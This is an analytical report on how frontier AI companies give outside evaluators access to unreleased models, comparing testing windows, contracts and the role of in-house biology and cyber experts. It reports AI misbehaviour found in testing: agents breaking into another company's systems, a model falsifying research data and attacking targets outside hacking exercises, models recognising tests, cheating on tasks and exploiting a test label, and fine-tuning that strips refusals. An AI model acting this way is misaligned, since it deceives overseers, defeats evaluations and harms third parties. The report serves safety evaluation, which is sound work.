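Some companies have begun to let outsiders see their work as employees do. In an "embedded assessment", independent evaluators work with a company's internal systems, documents and staff, usually in its offices. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that the company explain any refusal. Their paper is mainly about risks from a company's own use of AI, but the same arrangement could let an outside biologist follow a model through post-training.

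The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers need access equivalent to an employee's. It complains that, until recently, they often tested only the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator itself.

Early trials fell well short of that standard. One METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026. That summer, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance and that the investigators, though on site, could not query the main model involved.

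Later arrangements offer outside experts more access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises that embedded evaluators can "watch models take shape in training" and speak directly to employees. Accenture, a consultancy, will red-team models and test safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR and named SecureBio as another evaluator. If SecureBio's biologists had METR's access, they could start at the same checkpoint as Anthropic's own biologists.

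EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person METR team has company equipment and workspace. It also reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An outside evaluator who can observe a model during development but cannot assess its virology capabilities would not replace a staff virologist.

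OpenAI has moved more cautiously, signing agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

Embedded partners may also be unable to publish much of what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Such redactions make it harder for the public to check a company's claims, but they would not stop an outside biologist from warning the company about a dangerous checkpoint in time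 to change it.

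## A third view: staff experts matter for other reasons

On a third view, staff usually do start first, but companies employ them mainly for other reasons. Staff experts get better at elicitation by working on one model after another. They write tests that a program later runs on every checkpoint, advise the people who decide on release, and keep working on safeguards once the model is public. A company could want all of this even if its experts first saw each model as a release candidate.

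### Skill at elicitation

A tester who asks the wrong questions will underestimate a model, and the company may then release it with too few safeguards. After testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that getting a model's full scientific help "remains a challenging and error-prone process", even for expert researchers with long experience of language models. The model tended to build on whatever framing the user gave it, so it answered weak questions poorly. Better prompts and tools reduced some of its failings, but it rarely offered an original idea, however persistent the testers were.

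This is good evidence that elicitation is difficult, but Anthropic did not compare staff with outsiders, and its experienced researchers still made mistakes. Anthropic's in-house STEM Fellows joined the red teaming for the first time and tried to design a new or enhanced biological or chemical agent. They had to draw on their own knowledge to ask useful questions, and their plans were only marginally feasible. Specialists working from similar instructions rated their own scenarios as largely feasible. The comparison is loose because the specialists judged their own work, but it doesn't suggest that working at the company made elicitation easier.

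Outsiders can gain the same experience if companies keep inviting them back. SecureBio works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its specialists may see a wider range of models than an employee of either company.

Elicitation can also mean building tools. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its models could not break into simulated networks of about 50 computers on their own. One of its researchers and academic partners at Carnegie Mellon University built a toolkit that turned simple instructions into the detailed steps of an attack. With the toolkit, Claude reproduced an attack similar to a well-known theft of personal data from a credit agency. Testers without it would have thought the model much less dangerous. Anthropic expected parts of the toolkit to become obsolete as models improved, so experts have to keep updating this kind of skill.

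### Adversarial training of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights, so anyone can download them and train them further. An attacker could train away the refusals, and OpenAI could not fall back on classifiers or account bans. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff played the attacker before release to find out how dangerous the larger model could become.

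The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to make a helpful-only version, which almost never refused requests. For biology, they then trained it to answer questions using a web browser. Early experiments had shown that the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises.

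The biology scores rose substantially, mainly because the model no longer refused and had a browser. The model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. The cybersecurity training achieved little, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. The team also tried other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. The retrained model scored below o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger threshold. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

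OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its method rather than repeat the experiment. It later explained that training on this scale requires infrastructure and technical expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. Over several weeks, OpenAI shared records of the tests and details of the training, and the assessors recommended improvements. OpenAI changed the final training process in response to some recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others. SecureBio also worked with OpenAI to run four of its own biology tests on the retrained model, which scored about the same as o3.

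OpenAI's staff had little head start, because they worked on a nearly finished checkpoint. But they had computing power, the company's own training software and engineers who knew how to use it. Once OpenAI published the weights, every outside group had the model too, but a group without those resources still could not have repeated the work.

A company could lend an outside partner these resources. The deepest level of access that Charnock and colleagues propose would let a partner train a model towards any goal it chooses. The gpt-oss case is also a better argument for employing engineers than biologists, since removing refusals and adding a browser accounted for most of the improvement in biology. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that domain experts need to curate such data carefully. With more help from biologists, they might have produced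 a more dangerous model and therefore a better estimate of the worst case.

### Writing and maintaining automated tests

The gpt-oss team also introduced a biology test called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. For each procedure, they wrote three questions about what would happen if someone did a step wrong. The team kept 52 of more than 100 procedures, and 12 other experts answered one question about each to set a human baseline.

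Once such a test exists, the people who wrote it can influence a model's earliest testing without having early access to the model. Anthropic treats running the tests as a separate job. Its *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* builds systems that test models "during production training" and display the results while training continues. In the job description, the company asks for skills in programming and statistics but does not mention biology.

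Outsiders can write the tests, as SecureBio did with its virology questions. Anthropic also works with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, on a test in which the model studies measurements of RNA sequences and designs better sequences. Dyno has given the same challenge to 57 people since 2018 and marks the model's answers by the same standard, so Anthropic can compare the model with those people, which it could not have done by hiring one biologist.

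Maintaining the tests is a stronger reason to have experts on staff. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, the scores of two earlier models changed. Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, and Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%. This reversed their order, so Anthropic had to judge whether the difference was meaningful, and decided it was not. Anthropic also plans to retire a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by DNA manufacturers. The automatic marking could reject designs that might work and pass others that would not, and noticing this takes knowledge of biology.

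OpenAI has made this kind of maintenance an explicit part of a job. Its listing for *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* makes the researcher responsible for the scientific validity of the tests and for keeping old ones from becoming outdated. However, OpenAI was mainly looking for research engineers and listed no biology qualification. Its listing for *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* gives another employee the task of checking that the tests cover the most serious kinds of misuse.

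### Release decisions and work after launch

Google DeepMind puts particular weight on advising executives. The duties in its *Chemist* job listing include briefing them on test results and "directly influencing deployment 'Go/No-Go' decisions". Its listing for *Principal Virologist, Responsible Development and Innovation, DeepMind* puts explaining risks to senior leaders first among five duties and running biology tests last. Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, told Axios in *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company would not launch a model that had reached a critical capability level without appropriate protections. Executives need someone to explain whether a test result means a model has reached that level.

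Outside experts contribute to these decisions too. Anthropic uses external evaluators' findings when deciding whether to launch a model. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and rate how much it would help an expert or a novice, then used the ratings in its assessment before release. But these specialists gave their views through surveys, while an employee who attends the meeting can object if a manager misreads a result. However, an employee may be reluctant to recommend against a launch that the employer wants. Google DeepMind's job descriptions show how much influence it wants its experts to have, but not how often executives follow their advice.

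After launch, experts study how people use the model and whether the safeguards work. Anthropic's (2026) job description for a biological safety scientist includes analysing how safeguards perform on real traffic and finding gaps. The duties in Anthropic's *Research Manager, Biological Safety* include deciding when a safeguard is ready for use. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) describes a specialist who enforces the company's usage rules. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* covers judging reports from outside researchers in the company's biology bounty programme.

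Early access does not help experts deal with misuse of a model that is already public. Staff can see users' conversations, which a company has good reason not to share widely. A contractor could study those conversations under a confidentiality agreement, but the work lasts as long as the model is in use, so the contractor would be doing much the same job as an employee.

### What the job descriptions emphasise

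Job descriptions from 2026 give a rough idea of what companies want misuse experts to do. Google DeepMind's *Senior Virologist, DeepMind* is mainly about testing, while every duty in OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* concerns safeguards.

| Post | Duties listed | Main work | Reference to work during development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: biological safety scientist | 7 | Testing new models, preparing data for classifiers, studying live traffic | "throughout the model development lifecycle" |
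| Anthropic: biological safety manager | 11 | Leading the team, overseeing tests and classifiers, recommending whether to release | "throughout the model development lifecycle" |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical risks | 4 | Identifying risks, building and refining tests | None |
| OpenAI: biosafety red teaming | 10 | Red teaming, running the bounty programme, finding outside experts | None |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity risks | 5 | Building safeguards and testing them | None |
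| Google DeepMind: chemist | 5 | Designing tests, advising executives, improving safeguards | None |
| Google DeepMind: principal virologist | 5 | Advising executives, planning safeguards, running tests | "directly into the model development lifecycle" |
| Google DeepMind: senior virologist | 4 | Designing and running tests, planning safeguards | None |

None of the eight posts lists testing checkpoints as a separate duty. The references to the development lifecycle could include it, and "new models" could mean unfinished ones. All three companies test models during development, but in these posts early testing is at most one duty among several.

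Cybersecurity roles at the other two companies are similarly broad. Anthropic's *Lead, Frontier Red Team* role emphasises defence, including research on finding and patching software flaws. DeepMind wants an engineer to protect launches against several kinds of misuse by building tests, red teaming and developing safeguards.

These descriptions are weak evidence against the head start. Companies write them to attract applicants, and a long list of duties does not show how an expert spends the week. Companies may also leave out early access because applicants would take it for granted. The descriptions are better evidence that experts would have plenty to do without early access. However, Google DeepMind offered its chemist a 12-month contract, which fits poorly with the third view because it leaves little time to build skill over many generations of models.

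### If outsiders received every checkpoint

Defenders of the early-access argument can reply that all these advantages depend partly on early and frequent contact with models. Experts learn elicitation by using models, and OpenAI's staff knew which biology data to create for gpt-oss because they had tried the model first. An adviser who has followed a model through training can tell executives whether a worrying score is part of a trend. Someone who has seen which dangerous questions a model answers correctly can also help train its classifiers before launch.

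This reply combines experience with earlier models, which builds up over years, and a head start on a new model, which is the time between its first useful checkpoint and the day an outside partner gets access. Someone can have one without the other. A virologist who has tested ten models might receive the next one only as a release candidate, while a new employee could use its first checkpoint. A company would probably prefer the virologist for maintaining tests or advising on release, but the new employee might be more useful for finding a problem while there is still time to retrain the model.

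If outsiders received every checkpoint, a company could hand them much of its red teaming and more of its test writing. It would still need staff to decide which tests to trust, turn findings into better safeguards and respond to misuse after launch. More outside testing could increase some of this work. For example, much of OpenAI's biosafety red-teaming role consists of finding outside experts, managing them and judging what they report.

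The new embedded evaluators may provide a test of this view. Suppose Anthropic gives SecureBio's biologists the same access as its own and then stops hiring biologists to test new models, while still hiring them to work on safeguards. That would suggest that much of the in-house testers' value had come from exclusive early access. If Anthropic keeps hiring testers as before, the third view becomes more plausible, although a fast-growing company might do so anyway.

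## How long outside testers have had with unreleased models

Employees' head start is the time between the day they first test a model and the day outside partners get it. Companies and testers have published some of the dates when partners got access. Since the start of 2025, most outside access windows of known length have lasted between three days and three weeks. Few were for testing misuse, because many went to METR and Apollo Research, which study autonomy and deception.

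### Access windows up to February 2026

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects quotations about access from system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research. miclchen checked part of it, made corrections and advised readers who need verified figures to consult the original documents. The table below relies on this collection, so its overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single entry. Models released before 2025 are labelled "history" because testing arrangements have since changed. A dash means the collection has no figure.

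| Model and release | Tester | Subject | Access | Versions | End of access to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (history) | Outside experts | General red teaming | Recruitment from August 2022 | — | — |
| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 (history) | Outside red teamers | General red teaming | About 2.5 months before release | Several checkpoints | None: testing ran on into late June |
| o1-mini, September 12, 2024 (history) | METR | Autonomy, AI research | 12 days | — | 3 days |
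| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 (history) | METR | Autonomy, AI research | 6 days | — | 3 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Autonomy | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint | — |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Autonomy | About a week | — | — |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Autonomy | 15 days or three weeks | — | — |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | Autonomy | Three weeks, from July 10 | — | 6 days after preliminary results |
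| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | UK AISI | — | Under a week, from September 22 | An early checkpoint | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | Deception | Under a week | — | — |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Autonomy | Two weeks, from November 4 | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | UK AISI | — | 8 days, from November 13 | — | About 4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US CAISI | — | One week | — | — |
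| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | UK AISI | — | 3 working days | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US CAISI | — | One week | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Deception | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints | — |

The oldest entries are the least precise, though they seem to show long access periods. OpenAI began recruiting experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, but it did not publish when each expert received the model or how long they had it. Testers can also spend less time testing than they have access. In 2024, Google gave outside groups a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", and some of those groups worked on it only one to three days a week.

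OpenAI said METR's work on o3 lasted 15 days, and METR said it lasted three weeks. The two figures probably describe the same period, since they agree if OpenAI counted working days.

The longest precisely dated testing window since 2025 was for GPT-5. METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before release and shared preliminary results three weeks later. Microsoft's red team, with more than 70 experts, also spent several weeks testing GPT-5 checkpoints, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and therefore not a typical outside tester. The two government institutes had even more time in their 2025 work on safeguards.

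Apollo Research ran out of time to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic provided one checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26, and released the model on February 5. Apollo indicated that it had less time to test than those dates suggest, and it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop.

UK AISI had three working days with the same model. By the institute's rough timings, that is enough for automated question sets but not for a written report or expert red teaming. US CAISI had a week with Claude Opus 4.5, but red teaming took at least two or three days of it, which left little time to repeat an attack after a fix.

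### Access windows since April 2026

For more recent models, the testers and OpenAI have published some details themselves. A dash in the next table means OpenAI's system card or the tester's public summary has no figure.

| Model and release | Tester | Subject | Access | Versions | End of access to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Biology | 8 days, April 2–9 | Two checkpoints | 21 days at most |
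| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 26, 2026 (limited release) | SecureBio | Biology | — | Several checkpoints and a helpful-only version | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Autonomy | — | Final checkpoint and a helpful-only version | — |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | Apollo Research | Deception, sabotage | 3 days | Near-final version | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Alignment, ease of monitoring | "Limited" | — | — |
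| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Biology | — | A checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two with safeguards | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Cybersecurity | — | — | — |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17, 2026 | SecureBio | Biology | 19 days, October 26 to November 13 | One checkpoint with various safeguards | 4 days |

Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which was enough time for a lot of automated testing, though that testing may have settled little. According to OpenAI, Apollo could send requests in bulk on two of those days. In one test, the model worked on a simulated research project about the welfare of AI models and had the chance to falsify data. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo also made 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, and found no false labels.

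Although this looked like a large improvement, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction, given the short testing window and Astra's awareness that it might be in a test. When Apollo set the model to reason at length, its reasoning mentioned this possibility in 41% of samples, and in about half at the highest setting. Another 10,000 runs of the same test would not have helped much, because Apollo needed situations that Astra was less likely to recognise as tests, and those take people time to design.

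UK AISI also had limited time with Astra, though OpenAI did not publish how many days. The institute still had time to build a new test, based on recent cases in which models had attacked open-source software projects. The test placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

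The institute did not finish its other line of work, on whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning for signs of trouble. It completed four tests in which the model answered questions, but none in which the model carried out long tasks with tools, so it could not tell how much Astra's new abilities would help the model evade monitoring in practice. The institute warned that the limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis, and it was still running follow-up experiments on the hacking results.

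Experience with a developer's earlier models can partly make up for having less time with a new one. Four private red-teaming firms, which had worked with OpenAI on several earlier launches, tried to get past Astra's safeguards. OpenAI said these long relationships had let the testers learn its policies and refine their attacks from one model to the next. None of the four found an attack that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but it is hard to judge how reassuring that is without knowing how long they tried.

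### What SecureBio could do in biology

SecureBio's assessments are the closest documented match to a staff biologist's work. SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5, including the Easter weekend. OpenAI switched off its biology classifiers for the test, but the two checkpoints SecureBio tested still had their trained refusals.

In that time, SecureBio put four sets of biology questions to the later checkpoint, at least ten times each, and ran two sets of agent tasks. It also tried 542 prompts that test whether a model refuses the right requests. Three of its scientists held open-ended conversations with both checkpoints. All three had doctorates, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience in virology and microbiology. They spent about 22 hours in total on these conversations, or roughly one working day each.

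Eight days were enough to get a clear result on the model's knowledge. The later checkpoint scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any of the human experts who had taken it. In conversations with the model, the scientists also found things that no question set would have caught. Given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study that nobody had yet published. It also sometimes declined a request, suggested a safer alternative, and then included some of what it had just declined to provide.

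SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the model's refusals, so it remained unsure how reliable they were. It also could not determine how the released product would handle dangerous requests, because the classifiers were off. The refusals also made it harder to measure what the model knew. Two of the three scientists could not establish how much it knew about their own areas of virology, and on a set of protein-design tasks, the model refused so often that few usable results were left.

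With more days, SecureBio could have attacked the safeguards, but it would still have needed a helpful-only version of the model to avoid most of the refusals. Lacking that version was part of its disadvantage compared with a staff biologist, and OpenAI could have supplied it without extending the window.

OpenAI did supply a helpful-only version of its next flagship model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers several checkpoints, including one that OpenAI described as representative of the launch version and a helpful-only version of that checkpoint. One task measured whether the model could design genetic sequences that escape the screening used by companies that make DNA. The launch candidate refused. The helpful-only version achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded, although its method would be inconvenient for an attacker to use. A biologist with access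 only to the launch candidate would have learned nothing about this ability, no matter how long they had to test it.

SecureBio tested the safeguards last, running its refusal test only after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on June 26. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. It answered 99% of the harmless prompts. These results came too late to influence the first release. The harm was probably small, since only vetted users had the model, but a staff biologist could have run the same 542 prompts on a version with safeguards before that release.

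The next launch showed that an outsider could have done this too. OpenAI gave SecureBio safeguarded configurations of GPT-6 Astra early enough for its test results to appear in the system card on release day. Astra refused 82.9% of the high-risk prompts and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

SecureBio had time for nearly a full test cycle with GPT-6.2 Astra. It reported preliminary findings on October 30, received updated launch configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report a week later. Early on, it found that a version without classifiers rarely refused requests for help evading DNA screening. OpenAI then provided an updated version, which refused all of them. If SecureBio had been given only eight days again, its access would have ended on November 2, before the updated configurations arrived.

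### The standard of 20 business days

One yardstick for these windows is the European code's period of at least 20 business days (four working weeks) for most evaluations, which Charnock and colleagues assume at every access level. Another is the AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators that includes SecureBio. According to the standard, as miclchen quotes it, evaluators often need at least 20 business days to assess a substantially new system.

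Of the precisely dated windows since 2025, only METR's for GPT-5 could have met this standard. METR received its first checkpoint exactly 20 business days before release day. It delivered preliminary results after 17, and whether it kept the model until the launch is not public. The other windows are shorter:

| Model and tester | Business days |
|---|---|
| o3, METR | 15 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio | 15 |
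| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR (to preliminary findings) | 9 |
| GPT-5.5, SecureBio | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, UK AISI | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI | 5 at most |
| Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research | 3 at most |

These counts ignore public holidays and include the first and last day. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they run to SecureBio's final report.

Missing the standard is not always a serious failing, since both documents allow exceptions. Fifteen days may well have been enough for SecureBio to test GPT-6.2 Astra. It had tested GPT-6 Astra a few months before, so much of its preparation still applied, and it found mixed changes from earlier models but no distinct jump in biological ability.

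Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra are harder to defend. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, which makes it about as new as a system can be in AEF-1's sense. Apollo was testing for deception rather than hacking ability, but incomplete testing for deception is riskier when the model can break into well-protected systems.

The number of testing days also doesn't show how long the company had to act on the results. An outside partner could have 20 business days that end the day before release, leaving the company no time to respond. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra on a Friday, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. The short interval did little harm in this case because OpenAI had received the main warning two weeks earlier. If the final report had contained a serious finding, OpenAI would have had little more than a weekend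 to respond without postponing the launch.

### When staff are short of time too

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time its own staff and outside groups had for safety tests from months to days. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarised the report and the worry that the company was racing ahead without proper safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had shortened the schedule by making its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That fits the change it made to its Preparedness Framework the same month, when it began to rely more on automated tests.

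A shorter testing schedule weakens the case for in-house experts as well as the position of outside testers. In the earlier example, staff with 60 days completed 18 more rounds of automated tests and six more rounds of red teaming than a partner with eight days. If the company cuts its own testing to ten days and leaves the partner's window at eight, staff complete only one more round of each, and the company loses most of the head start it hired biologists for.

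The one extra round of red teaming that staff can still do matters a lot, because the partner completes none. The partner may also get fewer than eight days. If it starts five days late on a ten-day schedule, it can complete only one round of automated tests, while staff complete three. A shorter schedule therefore reduces the number of extra rounds staff can do, but it makes each day of delay more harmful to outside testing.

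The report of "days" cannot describe everyone's experience at OpenAI that spring. METR had about three weeks with o3, which OpenAI released in the same month, and about three with GPT-5 that summer. Perhaps some groups had days and others weeks, or the report mainly concerned the final round of tests, after earlier work on checkpoints. The difference matters for the head start, because a few days at the end could be enough for staff who had already tested the model for months, but not for an outsider seeing it for the first time.

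### The missing half of the comparison

Companies seldom publish when their own staff begin testing, so usually only the outside testers' time is known. GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception. OpenAI's staff had already been testing it for a few days when the company gave its public warning on August 7, so they had at least four weeks (about 20 business days) before release, while Apollo had at most three days.

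This schedule was unusual. OpenAI had delayed parts of the work to strengthen safeguards and had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The delays gave staff more time but did not give Apollo more, which suggests that a later launch date does not by itself lengthen outsiders' access. OpenAI may have wanted Apollo to test a version close to the final one, which would not have existed for most of that period.

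Staff also spent time on versions that outsiders may never have seen. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model received five protein designs and had to pick the ones that would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some interim checkpoints had worked out the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true". OpenAI decided to retire the test partly for this reason. The near-final Astra scored 0% on it, so someone who had tested only that version might not have noticed the flaw.

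The length of many outside testers' access remains unpublished. METR (2026) listed what OpenAI provided for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire, but gave no dates. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. Without knowing how long METR had, a reader cannot tell whether more time would have allowed it to repair the tasks and run them again.

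Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* praises OpenAI for the depth of evaluation it allowed, but again gives no dates. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its abstract describes tests with the cyber safeguards switched off but does not give the date the institute received the model. SecureBio has promised, in its published principles, to state its access window in its public reports and to admit when its access was insufficient. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results.

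Less is public about Google. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had criticised the company for refusing to confirm whether UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has said that it shared the model with the institute only after releasing it in March 2025. No pre-release testing period appears to be public for Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

The unpublished windows could be longer or shorter than the published ones. Companies have a reason to advertise generous access, and testers have a reason to disclose short windows that weakened their results, so the published figures may overrepresent both extremes. They also leave out most cases where an outside group requested a model and did not get it. One such case became public in September 2026, when ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described the first Anthropic model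 that UK AISI had been unable to test before release.

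## Why outside access starts late: contracts, security and politics

Before an outside partner can test an unreleased model, the company and the partner have to agree on a contract and protect the model from theft. If the partner is a government body, politics can also delay access. Some of this work only has to be done once, so the partner could start on the next model almost as early as staff do. Delays that recur with every model are a better reason to hire experts, but only if employees don't face them too.

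### What the contracts require

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors in November 2025. Assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers what they learn about OpenAI's business and technology, their own results, and the terms of the contract. They may use their results for non-commercial research and teaching, but they need OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The wording allows for cases in which OpenAI "licenses back" the right to use the results, presumably because OpenAI owns them.

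The restrictions affect early testing most. Results from a model version, including a checkpoint, stay confidential if OpenAI has not released that version by the proposed publication date. OpenAI never releases most interim checkpoints, so a biologist who finds something in one may still need permission to describe it after the model launches. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets. SecureBio has published results from more than one checkpoint of GPT-5.5, so OpenAI does approve some of this work. The terms also let assessors report everything to OpenAI, which matters more than publication for fixing the model.

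Many American universities refuse contracts that let a sponsor block publication, so a university virology laboratory might spend weeks negotiating a clause that a commercial contractor would sign at once.

Outside evaluators also need to keep some test questions private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If the questions reach the developer and end up in training data, a high score no longer means much. OpenAI has therefore agreed not to retain some assessors' data. A developer that hires the person who wrote the questions doesn't have to negotiate such terms, but the questions could still end up in training data because they are then on the company's own systems.

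A confidentiality agreement can cover many models, so most of this delay happens only once. A staff expert also signs confidentiality terms, but only on joining. Each publication needs its own review, but that happens after the testing. Access to helpful-only models is a more serious recurring problem. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models meant for the public, and it provides helpful-only versions under strict security when an evaluation needs them. If OpenAI decides this afresh for each model, a biologist may get an ordinary checkpoint on time and the more useful helpful-only version late.

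Few figures show how long these negotiations take. OpenAI published its terms but not how long partners take to agree to them, and partners who promised to keep the terms secret have reason to be careful about discussing the talks.

The cases with the clearest dates involve evaluators who work inside a company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, dates Anthropic's promise of such access to September 12, 2026. Within 33 days, by October 15, Anthropic had started giving it to METR. The two had already worked together for a year on reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, so a newcomer would probably have waited longer. OpenAI signed agreements roughly two months after its chief executive made a similar pledge. Apollo Research wrote in late September that it had spent a couple of months working towards becoming an embedded evaluator. These cases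 suggest that the process takes one to three months for an established evaluator, but none of them shows how much of that time went to legal negotiation.

### Nuclear weapons and classified knowledge

Nuclear weapons are a different case because the government holds the knowledge a tester needs. Anthropic partnered with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent about a year red teaming Claude models.

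After that year, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard. NNSA used what it had learned to draw up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic, whose staff turned the list into a classifier.

NNSA could not reveal certain secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial conversations. Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate hundreds of test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. By August 2025, about 16 months after the partnership began, Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic.

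In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were about weapons. A test with so few harmless prompts could miss a low rate of false alarms, which would still produce many wrong flags in real traffic, because almost all of it is harmless. Once in use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running.

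Much of what took 16 months only had to be done once. The classifier works on the text of conversations, so Anthropic can use it with a new model without asking NNSA to start again. NNSA still has to test new models to find out whether they can provide more information than the old ones.

Hiring a former weapons designer would not have avoided the delay, because the designer would still have been legally barred from sharing classified information with Anthropic colleagues who lacked clearance. Virology expertise is easier to bring in-house, since far more of the relevant knowledge is published or held by people who are free to change jobs. Anthropic still needed its own employees to build the classifier, which NNSA's weapons experts could not have installed in Claude themselves.

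### Security around unreleased checkpoints

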